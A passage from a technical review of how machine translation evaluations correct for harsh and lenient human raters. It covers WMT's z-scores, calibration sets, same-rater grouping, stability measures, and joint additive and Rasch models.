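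| Removed | Order changed, single sentences | Order changed, whole documents | Clusters changed, single sentences | Clusters changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

A cluster is a group of systems that WMT treats as tied. The organizers draw a cluster boundary below a system only if it is significantly better than every system ranked lower. Many of the changes in order were swaps within a cluster, where the order was already uncertain. Changes to the clusters are more serious because they affect which differences WMT reports as real. The counts include even the smallest changes, so they don't measure how far rankings moved.

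Rankings can be unstable even when every rater scores all systems equally often. In the running example, the garbled system R changed the winner by changing the weights of H and L. But the single-sentence batches contained nearly all systems, and their rankings changed far less often, so the uneven mix of systems probably causes most of the instability in the whole-document rankings.

Removing scores also leaves less data, which alone could make a ranking less stable. To rule this out, Knowles kept the human translations but divided their raw scores by a number between 1.25 and 10, as if a worse system had taken their place. The whole-document rankings again changed more often. In the 2020 English-German evaluation, this reversed the order of two systems, AFRL and PROMT, even though their own raw scores stayed the same.

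| Human scores divided by | AFRL and PROMT |
|---|---|
| 1 (original scores) | Same cluster, AFRL ahead |
| 1.25 or 1.5 | AFRL significantly better |
| 2 | PROMT significantly better |
| 4 or 10 | Same cluster, PROMT ahead |

PROMT probably shared more of its batches with human translations, so it gained more when their scores fell. Knowles chose this case because it was dramatic. It was also unusual, with more than one human translation and only about 1,120 scores per system. But the same year's Chinese-English evaluation was also affected, even with over 2,000 scores per system. WMT had found VolcTrans significantly better than every other system there. As the human scores fell, VolcTrans dropped in rank and its cluster merged with the one below.

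An evaluator can look for signs of the problem by comparing the raw and standardized rankings. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) takes a close match between the two as a sign that the systems were evenly distributed among the workers, though it adds that the uniform, text-only task may also have contributed. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it can come from an uneven distribution, real differences in leniency, or dividing by each rater's spread.

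### One rater with many means

Normalizing by batch treats the same person as a new rater every hundred segments. Two equal scores from that person can become different z-scores, and a higher score can end up below a lower one. Suppose a rater gives P's translation 80 in a batch with a mean of 85, and Q's translation 75 in a batch with a mean of 70. The rater scored P higher, but subtracting the batch means leaves P with -5 and Q with +5.

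WMT still normalized by batch in 2022, and Knowles and Lo measured how much this changed the order of each rater's scores. The rank correlation between a rater's raw scores and batch-level z-scores was above 0.9 in most cases but fell as low as 0.76. It would always have been 1 if WMT had used a single mean and standard deviation for each rater, because that preserves the order of the scores.

Batch means would be useful if raters became harsher or more lenient from one session to the next. Knowles and Lo found that a rater's batch means varied quite a bit, but they could not tell how much of this variation came from the rater and how much from the material.

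Using one mean per rater avoids the reordering, but it doesn't guarantee that raters' means are comparable. On Amazon's crowdsourcing site, WMT computed z-scores for each worker. Removing the human translations still changed the order in 8 of the 9 whole-document rankings from that site, compared with 10 of the 16 that used batch-level z-scores. The quality checks also differed, so these figures don't show that normalizing by worker is worse. But if a crowdworker stops after one batch, their mean is no better than a batch mean. Knowles concludes that normalizing by rater works only if raters see similar mixes of systems and documents.

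In 2023, WMT stopped using z-scores in its official rankings because they can make a system's result depend on the other systems evaluated with it. It instead ranked systems by their average raw scores and tried to distribute each system evenly among the raters. Any remaining imbalance lets a harsh rater lower some systems' averages more than others'.

### Scoring the same segments first

With a calibration set, an evaluator can measure leniency separately. Every rater scores the same segments in addition to their normal work, and the evaluator computes each rater's mean, c_r, and spread, t_r, from those segments alone. The rater's other scores then become:

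adjusted score = (x - c_r) / t_r

All raters score the same texts from the same systems in the calibration set, so differences between their averages on it come from leniency and chance. If X and Y both average 70 on the set, they are equally lenient, and X's other translations were ten points better. If X averages 75 and Y averages 65, leniency explains the whole ten-point gap. If the averages are 72 and 68, it explains four of the ten points.

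Subtracting c_r does not correct for how easy the rater's other texts were. In the English-Lithuanian data, Knowles found that some documents were easy and others hard for nearly all the machine systems, so systems scored on different documents can be ranked unfairly even if all raters use the scale in the same way. The simplest solution is to score every system on the same documents, as WMT did in 2022 for the six language pairs with calibration sets. Same-rater grouping also gives all versions of a document to one rater, which Knowles and Lo thought would tire raters too much to be feasible.

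WMT's 2022 calibration sets each contained up to 100 randomly chosen segments from 8 to 15 document excerpts, translated by 6 to 12 systems. The burden of rating a calibration set depends on how much other work each rater does.

| Language pair | Raters | Median number of other segments per rater | Calibration as a share of the median rater's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Czech | 16 | 900 | 10% |
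| English-German | 14 | 1,200 | 8% |
| English-Croatian | 13 | 1,200 | 8% |
| English-Japanese | 17 | 800 | 11% |
| English-Chinese | 8 | 3,600 | 3% |
| Chinese-English | 12 | 1,400 | 7% |

In three of the six language pairs, at least one rater scored only 200 segments besides the calibration set, so calibration made up a third of their work. For English-Czech, ten more people scored only the calibration set. The 17 English-Japanese raters produced 1,700 scores for the same small set, about as many as WMT often collects for an entire system.

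For raters who score many items, the calibration set may not give the better estimate. Suppose a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a quarter of their variance reflects quality that all raters perceive, which fits the median correlation between the English-Japanese raters. The other three quarters, a variance of 300, is particular to the rater. A mean over 100 calibration segments then has a sampling error of √(300/100), or 1.7 points.

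A rater's ordinary scores are less reliable per segment than calibration scores because the quality of the material also varies. If the rater works on random ten-segment excerpts, and all segments in an excerpt are equally good, the sampling error of a mean over n segments is √(1300/n), or 3.6 points for 100 segments and 1.1 points for 1,000. The rater's own mean becomes more precise than the calibration mean after about 430 segments. A calibration set is therefore most useful for raters who score few segments, though it also takes up the largest share of their work. It is also useful when segments aren't assigned at random, because scoring more of them then won't make the rater's own mean reliable. Models that estimate harshness and quality together can use both calibration scores and ordinary scores.

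The 2022 data fits this calculation. Knowles and Lo found that raters who completed many batches tended to have similar mean scores on the calibration set and on all their segments.

In MQM, a random set of 100 segments may be too small. At 0.65 errors per segment, the set would contain 65 errors, and by the earlier estimate the sampling error of a rater's mean would be about 17 percent. At one error per ten segments, the sampling error would be over 40 percent. An evaluator could get more information from the same amount of work by choosing translations known to contain errors.

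Another way to create shared material is to have several raters score every segment. Popov and colleagues tried this in an additional experiment, with three raters per segment instead of one. The averaged scores varied less and the ranking changed slightly, but the number of clusters stayed the same. Using three raters per segment also costs three times as much as using one.

### Comparing languages through English

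Raters who work in different languages have no translations in common. If the Hindi raters give their system 4.9 out of 5 and the Bulgarian raters give theirs 3.7, the Hindi system may be better or the Hindi raters may be more lenient. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at Meta, which wanted to know whether its translations were good enough to use in each language. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, they addressed it by using the one language all their raters knew.

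Their calibration set consisted of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair was a machine translation into English and the other was a human translation of the same source. Raters judged how closely the meanings matched, on a scale from 1 to 5. Licht and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of quality and on which several earlier raters had agreed, and they used those earlier scores as the consensus. The adjustment is then a simple shift:

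adjusted score = original score + consensus score - score on the calibration set

If the consensus score for the set is 3.0 and a rater gives it 3.2, the rater's other scores drop by 0.2. To compare languages, Licht and colleagues took the raters' median score for each sentence pair, averaged these medians, and calculated one shift per language pair.

Subtraction can change the ranking here because each group of raters scores only its own language, whereas it could not when all raters scored all the video clips or systems equally often. For translation into English, the shift lowered Hindi from 4.94 to 4.64 (first to third of the 14 languages) and Slovenian from 4.88 to 4.47 (second to fifth), and raised Bulgarian from 3.70 to 4.19 (tenth to seventh).

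Nobody knows the true ranking, so Licht and colleagues checked the results in two ways. The new order was closer to what they expected from the amount of training data and each language's similarity to English. The scores also agreed better with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Adjustment | Correlation with BLEU, into English | Correlation with BLEU, out of English |
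|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.711 |
| Calibration set | 0.946 | 0.772 |
| Human translations set to the same score | 0.926 | 0.749 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.757 |

Setting the human translations to the same score assumes that they are equally good in every language, which may be why it helped less. The evidence for the calibration set is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only 14 languages and a crude automatic measure, BLEU. BLEU is more informative for translation into English, where all systems had the same human translations as references.

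Licht and colleagues rightly caution that their correction assumes raters apply the same standard to the calibration set as to their normal work. On the calibration set, raters compare two English sentences, while in their normal work they compare a translation with a source in another language. A rater who is strict about English paraphrases might be lenient about translations into their native language, and the correction would then make their scores less accurate.

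A shift can also produce impossible scores. With both adjustments, the score for Georgian into English fell to 0.90 on a scale that starts at 1. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a later Meta project, therefore tried a "moderated" version that keeps scores between 1 and 5 and weakens extreme shifts. It also tried limiting the size of the shift or multiplying it by a constant. All versions agreed better with automatic scores than the uncalibrated ratings did, but none was dramatically better than the others.

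### Whether habits carry over

Using a calibration set assumes that raters score it the way they score everything else. Knowles and Lo saw stable score ranges in raters' later work, which supports this assumption. But the sets contained none of the deliberately damaged translations, which most raters scored near zero. We can't learn how a rater scores very bad translations from a set of mostly good ones, and two raters with the same spread of scores on the set may differ widely on a weak system. Knowles and Lo therefore suggest choosing the segments by hand to cover the expected range of quality.

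A rater's standard can also change with what they have just read. WMT's quality checks repeated some documents with random segments damaged, so raters scored the undamaged segments twice. In the 2022 data, Knowles and Lo compared the two scores:

| Position of the undamaged segment | Pairs of scores | Average change the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any damaged segment | 2,378 | +0.26 points |
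| After a damaged segment | 8,924 | -1.9 points |

Most raters often gave exactly the same score twice, and the English-Japanese data showed no such effect. The damage was also extreme, so ordinary bad translations probably have a smaller effect. Still, a two-point drop is large compared with the gaps between good systems. If weak translations make raters harsher, a calibration set scored beforehand won't measure the change.

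The timing of the calibration set therefore matters. Knowles and Lo point out that scoring it first may give all raters a common idea of the quality to expect. Mixing it into the normal work measures raters' habits during the work itself. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), Meta's speech and text translation project, mixed the calibration items in. Because it used up to 30 raters per language pair, it calculated one correction for each group rather than for each rater. This makes languages more comparable but doesn't correct for differences between raters within a group.

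*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested carry-over directly, with AI models grading essays. It estimated each model's harshness from 100 essays and applied the correction to others. On essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, one especially harsh model failed 56 percent of all essays when their reference scores were passing ones. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. Most of the bias on new essays was gone, but 26 percent were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Correcting a rater's average cannot fix disagreements about individual essays, though these matter less when ranking systems.

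## A direct test of the schemes on translation ratings

Mean, error-count and z-score normalization make different assumptions about raters, and one way to choose between them is to test them on real ratings. Riley and colleagues simulated hundreds of evaluations from a large collection of MQM ratings and checked which normalization most often produced the same ranking when the evaluation was repeated.

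The ratings cover systems from WMT's 2022 evaluation. For each document, the same three professional translators rated every system's version.

| | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Segment ratings | 59,175 | 79,443 |

The source documents are the same in both sets, but English-German raters saw at most the first ten segments of each document. These raters rotated through seven groups of 25 or 26 documents, working with different colleagues on each group. For English-Chinese, three raters rated half of the documents and the other three rated the rest.

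Each document had ratings from three raters, so the researchers could simulate many different studies from the same data. In the simplest case, they chose some documents, picked one rater for each, applied a correction and ranked the systems.

### How often a ranking repeats

Nobody knows the true order of the systems, so Riley and colleagues judged each method by its stability, meaning how well one study's results hold up in a repeat. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every significant difference in one study has the same direction in another study of the same design:

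SRP = (1 / N) × sum over ordered pairs of studies (e1, e2) of SR(e1, e2)

N is the number of ordered pairs. SR(e1, e2) is 1 if every system that is significantly better than another in e1 is also ahead of it in e2, whether or not the second difference is significant. Otherwise it is 0. Here is an example with three studies of three systems:

| Study | Order, best first | Significant differences |
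|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A over C, B over C |
| 2 | B, A, C | B over C |
| 3 | A, C, B | A over B |

Both of study 1's significant differences hold in study 2, and study 2's only significant difference holds in study 1. Study 3's difference also holds in study 1, but study 1's differences do not both hold in study 3, where C is ahead of B. Neither study 2's difference nor study 3's holds in the other study. Three of the six ordered pairs of studies succeed, so the stable ranking probability is 0.5.

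To test whether the difference between two systems was significant, the researchers randomly swapped the systems' labels document by document and checked how often the resulting gap was at least as large as the real one. They repeated this 500 times for each pair of systems and used a significance threshold of 5 percent.

The measure gives no credit for partial agreement. Suppose a study of 15 systems finds significant differences in 80 of the 105 pairs, and each difference has an independent 99 percent chance of holding in a repeat. All 80 would hold only 45 percent of the time. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of their systems are so far apart that almost any study separates them. Those easy pairs dominate Kendall's tau, a common measure of how similar two rankings are, so it hardly varies between designs. They tried about a dozen measures and reached the same conclusions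 with all of them.

Most results rest on 250 simulated studies per setting, with 50 drawn from each set of documents. The researchers compared only studies of the same documents because developers usually test on a fixed set. When each document has a single rating, two such studies share about a third of their ratings by chance, since there are only three raters to pick from. A real repeat would share none, so the probabilities are probably too high. The overlap is the same for every correction, so the comparison between corrections should still be fair.

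### Who rates what

The clearest result is that same-rater grouping, which gives one rater every system's version of a document, produced far more stable rankings than unrestricted assignment at every study size. For English-German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Riley and colleagues also tried giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, possibly of different documents. This was much better than no grouping but generally not as good as same-rater grouping.

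Grouping matters so much because, without it, a harsh rater can by chance score more of one system's translations than another's. Suppose two raters share 100 documents of equal length, and the harsher one gives 0.8 points more per segment, about the range that Freitag and colleagues found among their English-German raters. If a coin flip decides who rates each translation, the harsh rater might get 55 of system P's translations and 45 of system Q's. That adds 0.44 points to P's average and 0.36 to Q's, so P looks 0.08 points worse just because of who rated it, which is enough to reorder the closest English-German systems. An imbalance at least this large occurs for nearly one pair of systems in five.

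Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system removes this problem. Same-rater grouping also helps when a rater is harsh about a particular kind of text, because the harshness then lowers every system's scores equally.

The results on workload are less clear. Riley and colleagues measured how evenly a study divides the work with normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = -(sum over raters of p_r × log p_r) / log R

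Here p_r is rater r's share of the work and R is the number of raters. The value is 1 if all raters do the same amount and 0 if one person does everything. Because each group of documents had its own raters, the lowest possible values were 0.51 for English-German and 0.38 for English-Chinese. At the English-Chinese minimum, two of the six raters do half the work each.

English-German studies were more stable with equal workloads, but English-Chinese studies were more stable with very unequal ones. Riley and colleagues explain this by how well pairs of raters agreed on the order of the systems, measured with Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders):

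| Rankings compared | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| From single documents, averaged | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| From all documents that both raters scored | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English-Chinese raters agreed well on the overall ranking, so it made little difference which of them rated most of the documents. They agreed less on individual documents, so the results varied more when each rater rated only a few.

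The two sets are not quite comparable, though. English-Chinese raters who worked together shared 90 or 91 documents, while English-German pairs shared at most 52. Rankings based on more documents are less noisy, so the 0.85 may partly reflect more data rather than better agreement. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

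They also compared one rating per item with two ratings per item on half as many documents, which takes the same number of ratings. One rating per item was consistently more stable. But no two raters then score the same material, so an evaluator who normalizes the ratings has to compare raters by their averages on different documents.

### How the corrections compared

Riley and colleagues published the results for the corrections as curves without numbers, so the sizes are approximate.

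| Design | Z-scores | Mean normalization | Error-count normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-rater grouping, equal workloads | Most stable, often by little | Less stable than z-scores | Less stable than z-scores |
| Same-rater grouping, very unequal workloads | Clear gain | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| No grouping | Clear gain | Slightly smaller gain | Little gain |

In the first design, z-scores had a larger advantage for English-German in small studies and quite a small one in large studies. For English-Chinese, their advantage was generally modest. The calculation of the best rater weights also implies that the corrections should differ little when raters mark similar numbers of errors.

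When workloads were very unequal, z-scores made studies more stable in both language pairs. For English-German, these studies were still less stable than those with equal workloads and raw scores. For English-Chinese, studies with unequal workloads were already more stable than those with equal workloads, and z-scores increased the difference.

One possible reason is that a harsh rater can dominate more easily when few people do most of the work. Suppose one rater marks twice as many errors as everyone else, so that their mean, spread and the gaps they see between systems are all twice as large. The table shows how much of the final gap between two systems comes from this rater if all raters see the same relative difference.

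| Division of work | Raw scores | Mean or z-score | Error-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven raters, equal shares | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| Three raters with 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, the harsh one with 3/7 | 60% | 43% | 64% |

The second row is the most unequal division that the English-German data allowed. Error-count normalization makes the dominance slightly worse than it is with raw scores because it gives more weight to raters who do more work, which may be why it gave inconsistent results. The example doesn't explain why z-scores did better than mean normalization, since the two give the same result here. They match only because the harsh rater's mean and spread both double, which need not happen in real ratings.

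Without grouping, some systems get more than their share of harsh raters. Z-score and mean normalization remove part of that disadvantage, while error-count normalization leaves much of it. For English-Chinese, normalization could bring ungrouped studies up to the level of grouped ones.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", because the largest gains came in designs they advise against. An evaluator who uses same-rater grouping and divides the work equally gains little from them. Z-scores are more useful when organizers have already collected ratings without these precautions.

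### Why z-scores did not distort these rankings

Z-scores helped in ungrouped studies, which seems to contradict Knowles's experiments, where z-scores made rankings depend on which other systems shared a batch. The results differ because the studies differed in how comparable the raters' material was.

In an ungrouped English-German study that uses all the documents, each rater scores about 388 items. About 26 come from each system, typically give or take four, so all raters see nearly the same mix of good and bad systems. The worst system, M2M100, averages 1.56 penalty points more than the systems' overall mean, so four extra items from it would raise a rater's mean by less than 0.02 points. That shift affects the comparison of two other systems only if the rater scored one of them more often than the other.

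WMT's batches in 2019 were far smaller and often left some systems out, so a single strong system could change a batch's mean considerably.

So the two findings are compatible. Z-scores help with uneven assignment if each rater has many items drawn at random from a shared pool. The simulations don't cover studies in which organizers give some raters systematically better systems than others.

### A ranking can be stable and wrong

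Stable ranking probability measures only how consistent rankings are, so a rule that always ranked systems alphabetically and called every difference significant would score a perfect 1. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that making a ranking more stable could move it further from the true one.

The example with raters H and L shows how a correction could make a wrong ranking repeatable. Z-scores put P first, but if the extra errors H marked are real, Q may well be the better system. Repeating the study with the same raters and documents would still put P first if the raters were consistent.

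A method could also raise its score on this measure by detecting fewer significant differences, because a study that finds none agrees with every other study by definition. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of z-scores, since Kendall's tau can't be raised this way and led to the same conclusions. Still, anyone who uses the measure should also report how many significant differences each method found.

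Checking the rankings against a trusted one would be better, but a trusted ranking is hard to find. One based on the average of all three ratings for each item would favor whichever correction the evaluator applied before averaging, or no correction if none was applied. More careful ratings by other people could serve as an independent standard, but only to the extent that those people's judgment can be trusted.

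The study also covers only two language pairs, one evaluation year and 13 professional raters who knew the task well. Results could be quite different for crowdworkers, who are more likely to rate carelessly. The study tests only the ranking of systems, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how good one system is in absolute terms.

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of correction. On a sample of WMT's English-Russian translations, Popov and colleagues found that the original raters' scores from 0 to 100 divided eight systems into two clusters, one of which contained seven systems. Scores from the group with stricter entry requirements produced six clusters under nearly the same procedure. Riley and colleagues did not simulate switching to more strictly selected raters.

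Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison since 2024, so the evidence for z-scores over the other two corrections still comes largely from this one experiment.

### Current practice

Some researchers have followed the recommendation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary MQM with a version that shows raters two translations side by side. The same three raters scored all systems' versions of a document, and the researchers converted the MQM scores to z-scores.

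They nevertheless excluded one Chinese-English rater as an outlier, along with every segment that rater had scored, which left 220 of 377 segments. The excluded rater had marked significantly more errors than the others, and may have either marked false errors or been unusually thorough. Exclusion also discarded the other raters' work on the same segments, whereas z-scores would only have reduced this rater's weight.

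Crowdsourced evaluations sometimes standardize scores too. In the text-only part of *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, raw and standardized scores mostly agreed, but two systems, LT22 and JDExploreAcademy, would have ranked higher on raw scores.

WMT dropped z-scores in 2023 and still ranked systems by plain averages in 2025. Kocmi reports that the 2025 evaluation used Error Span Annotation for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. For Error Span Annotation, WMT averaged two ratings per segment. Riley and colleagues recommend the opposite for ranking systems on a fixed budget, but the second rating also let WMT measure agreement and test automatic metrics.

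The organizers also replaced their usual quality checks with a control task that every rater of a language completed once. This task is effectively a calibration set, and Kocmi notes that it can be used to model each rater's bias and reliability, but the official ranking does not use it to adjust scores.

| Language pair | Raters | Ratings | Correlation between raters on the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
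| English-Japanese | 40 | 7,182 | 0.28 |
| English-Chinese | 39 | 7,524 | 0.23 |
| English-Estonian | 8 | 7,220 | 0.53 |
| English-Icelandic | 5 | 7,676 | 0.69 |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 7,562 | 0.96 |

The English-Japanese and English-Chinese raters averaged fewer than 200 ratings each. That is little data for estimating a mean and spread, and the low correlations suggest that much of the disagreement is about which translations are better. The value for Egyptian Arabic is probably high because many of the systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and several averaged below 4 points out of 100, which gave the raters an easy distinction to agree on.

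None of the corrections can fix a penalty that falls on only a few systems, as happened in the English-Serbian evaluation, because they rescale all of a rater's scores. The task asked for Cyrillic script, but some systems wrote in Latin script. In a number of segments, raters marked every word as an error for this reason alone, yet their scores ranged from 10 to 90. One affected system, UvA-MT, averaged 76.2, against 90.0 for Claude 4. When a translation researcher annotated 40 of the documents again, the two systems scored about the same.

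### Several translations on one screen

For 2026, WMT switched to Contrastive Error Span Annotation, in which raters see three systems' translations at once and score each from 0 to 100. WMT's task descriptions don't mention any correction for harsh or lenient raters. Zouhar and colleagues, who developed the method, say that simple averages give a usable ranking "without the need for post-hoc corrections". The corrections they mean are the statistical models that evaluators use when some systems have faced stronger competitors than others, and they did not test rater normalization.

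Their main experiment tested whether raters agree more when they see more translations together. Professional translators rated ten systems' English-Japanese translations of 97 segments, with one to four translations on screen at a time. Each rater saw all versions of a document, so the experiment also used same-rater grouping.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when a rater repeats a translation | Stability |
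|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 0.797 |

Stability here means how closely rankings from part of the data match the ranking from all of it, measured with Kendall's tau. Showing three translations together gave the most stable rankings, but the improvement over showing one was tiny. Showing translations together saves nearly a third of the time, but it only reduced the difference between raters from 20 points to 17, which is still much larger than the difference when the same person rated a translation twice.

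Side-by-side rating seems to help more with a rater's own inconsistency. Song and colleagues looked at errors shared by two systems' translations. In ordinary MQM, Chinese-English raters marked the same words in both translations only 27 percent of the time. This rose to 68 percent when they saw the two translations side by side. For English-German, it rose from 45 to 79 percent. Normalization can't do this because it can't recover an error that a rater marked in one translation but missed in the other.

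The number of translations on the screen also affects the scores themselves. All ten systems scored higher with two translations than with one. The best system on the single-translation screens, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 80.4 to 85.4 points, and the worst, Laniqo, from 58.0 to 68.7. Mixing the two layouts in one evaluation would therefore create score differences that look like differences in rater harshness.

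The other translations on the same screen have a smaller effect. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. They consider this harmless because they chose the translations for each screen at random, so each system's translations appeared beside strong ones about equally often.

WMT's 2026 evaluation may not have had that protection. WMT planned "dynamic sampling", in which earlier results influence which systems raters see next. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the plan evidently went ahead. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the software that WMT used. Its dynamic mode usually picks from the current leaders. If WMT's version worked similarly, strong systems would share screens with other strong systems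 more often than weak ones would, and lose slightly more points as a result.

Dynamic sampling also makes raters' averages harder to interpret. A rater who joins late sees mostly strong systems and should have a high mean even if they are no more lenient than others. Subtracting that mean would unfairly lower those systems' scores. Raw averages avoid this error, but they let a harsh rater who joins late lower the leading systems' scores most. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that even with random assignment, a pessimistic rater can see one system more often than others.

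The size of the evaluation offers only limited protection. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 raters took part in 23 campaigns, and the busiest supplied 3.8 percent of all annotations. An average campaign contains 4.3 percent of the annotations, so if this rater worked on a single campaign of average size, they did nearly nine tenths of it.

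## Estimating harshness and quality together

Instead of treating a rater's whole mean as harshness, an evaluator can fit one model to all the scores in the study and estimate harshness and quality together. The simplest model is additive, like the one that Janowski and Pinson used for video clips:

score = quality of the output + harshness of the rater + noise

A harsh rater's harshness is a positive number when scores are penalty points and a negative number when they come from a slider from 0 to 100. The usual fitting method is least squares, which finds the values of quality and harshness that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) applies the model to panels that assess grant proposals or students' work, and traces it to the statistician R. A. Fisher's work on crop trials.

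Suppose system P deserves 3 penalty points per segment and Q deserves 5, so Q is truly 2 points worse. A harsh rater adds 4 points to every score, and a lenient rater adds none. Each system has 100 segments, and no segment goes to both raters.

| Rater | P: segments | P: average | Q: segments | Q: average | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 25 | 7 | 75 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Lenient | 75 | 3 | 25 | 5 | 3.5 |

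On the raw scores, P averages 4 and Q averages 8, a gap twice as large as the true one. Subtracting each rater's mean shrinks the gap to 1.5, which is too small. The raters' means differ by 5 points, but only 4 of those come from harshness, and the other point comes from the harsh rater's larger share of P.

The joint fit separates the two causes. Let d be the true gap between the systems and h the gap between the raters. The harsh rater scored 75 percent of Q and 25 percent of P, so half of h ends up in the gap between the systems' averages. For the same reason, half of d ends up in the gap between the raters' means:

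d + h/2 = 4

h + d/2 = 5

The solution is d = 2 and h = 4. A program can also reach this solution in steps. It first uses each rater's mean as the estimate of their harshness, which gives a gap of 1.5 between the systems. It then removes the effect of that gap from the raters' means, recalculates the gap as 1.875, and repeats until the estimates settle at 2 and 4. Subtracting rater means is therefore equivalent to stopping the joint fit after its first step.

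The fit removes the bias caused by the uneven split, but the split still makes the estimated gap less precise when scores are noisy. An even split would give the same precision with three quarters as many segments.

Like subtraction, the additive model changes nothing if every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), each of four raters scored all 148 submissions from teams in a creativity experiment. A least-squares fit put the harshest and most lenient raters 2.3 points apart, but correcting for this did not change the teams' scores.

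For MQM's penalty points, a multiplicative model is more natural, with expected points equal to quality times harshness.

MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors who scored 3,000 items from 0 to 100 and whose biases had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points. The additive model reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, while plain averaging needed more than six per item to reach the same error. The simulated scores followed the additive model by design, so the gains on real scores are probably smaller.

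### What links one rater to another

A joint fit can't compare raters who have nothing in common, such as Knowles's raters X and Y, any better than the simple formulas can. Suppose raters A and B score only the first half of the documents, C and D score only the second half, and the model gives every output its own quality. Adding 3 points to the harshness of A and B and 3 points to the quality of everything they scored leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, the software then reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Only comparisons within each half are valid.

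One rater who scores outputs from both halves removes the ambiguity. Raters A and C can also be linked indirectly, without scoring any of the same outputs, if each shares some with rater B. MacKay and colleagues prove that, once the average harshness is set to zero, the additive model has a single solution if and only if such chains connect all raters and outputs.

The two groups of English-Chinese raters in Riley and colleagues' data shared no documents. Their only link is that both scored outputs from all 13 systems. To use that link, the model must estimate one quality per system instead of one per output.

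Linking through systems alone assumes that a system's translations are equally good in every rater's share. In the example above, suppose the 25 segments of P that went to the harsh rater were unusually difficult and deserved two more points each. That rater would see no gap between the systems, and the joint fit would give a gap of 1 instead of 2. Same-rater grouping prevents this error only for texts that are equally hard for all systems.

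Shared outputs are a safer link between raters, but they require extra ratings, and Riley and colleagues recommend only one rating per item. With their seven raters and one rating for each of their 2,715 English-German items, a model with a separate quality for each item would have to estimate 2,721 numbers from 2,715 scores.

A small set of performances scored by every rater can be enough to put all raters on one scale. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) examined a spoken English test in which raters had few examinees in common. All raters also scored six benchmark recordings, and even smaller subsets of these were enough to link them. Recordings of strong speakers gave the most stable links, and those of weak speakers the least. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) also recommends a common set for all raters when most performances get only one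 rating.

When raters have few items in common, the results are very uncertain. MacKay and colleagues used data based on a university competition in which 11 assessors graded 43 grant proposals, with two assessors for each. The additive model estimated biases from -20.7 to +14.6 points, and its top ten differed from the top ten by plain average by four proposals. But the model had to estimate 53 parameters from 86 scores. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes models for extra parameters, slightly but not decisively favored plain averaging, while a conventional F-test on the published residuals favors the model with biases (p < 0.01). MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better plan for assigning proposals to assessors.

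### The many-facet Rasch model

Additive corrections can push a score off the end of a short scale, as happened to Georgian in Meta's comparison of languages. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids this by predicting the probability of each possible score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use it in this form:

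log(probability of score k / probability of score k - 1) = quality - difficulty - severity - threshold for k

Quality is a property of the output. Each criterion has its own difficulty, since high marks may be harder to earn for coverage than for grammar. Severity is the rater's harshness. The threshold for k is the level of quality at which scores k and k - 1 are equally likely, after allowing for difficulty and severity. All four terms are measured in logits. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of each score against the next lower one by 2.7.

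The same severity has a different effect in different parts of the scale. For a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, the model predicts these average scores:

| Quality of the output | Rater with severity 0 | Rater with severity 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 4.48 | 0.31 |

The harsh rater takes almost a point off a middling output but only a third of a point off an excellent one, because both raters score the excellent one near the top of the scale.

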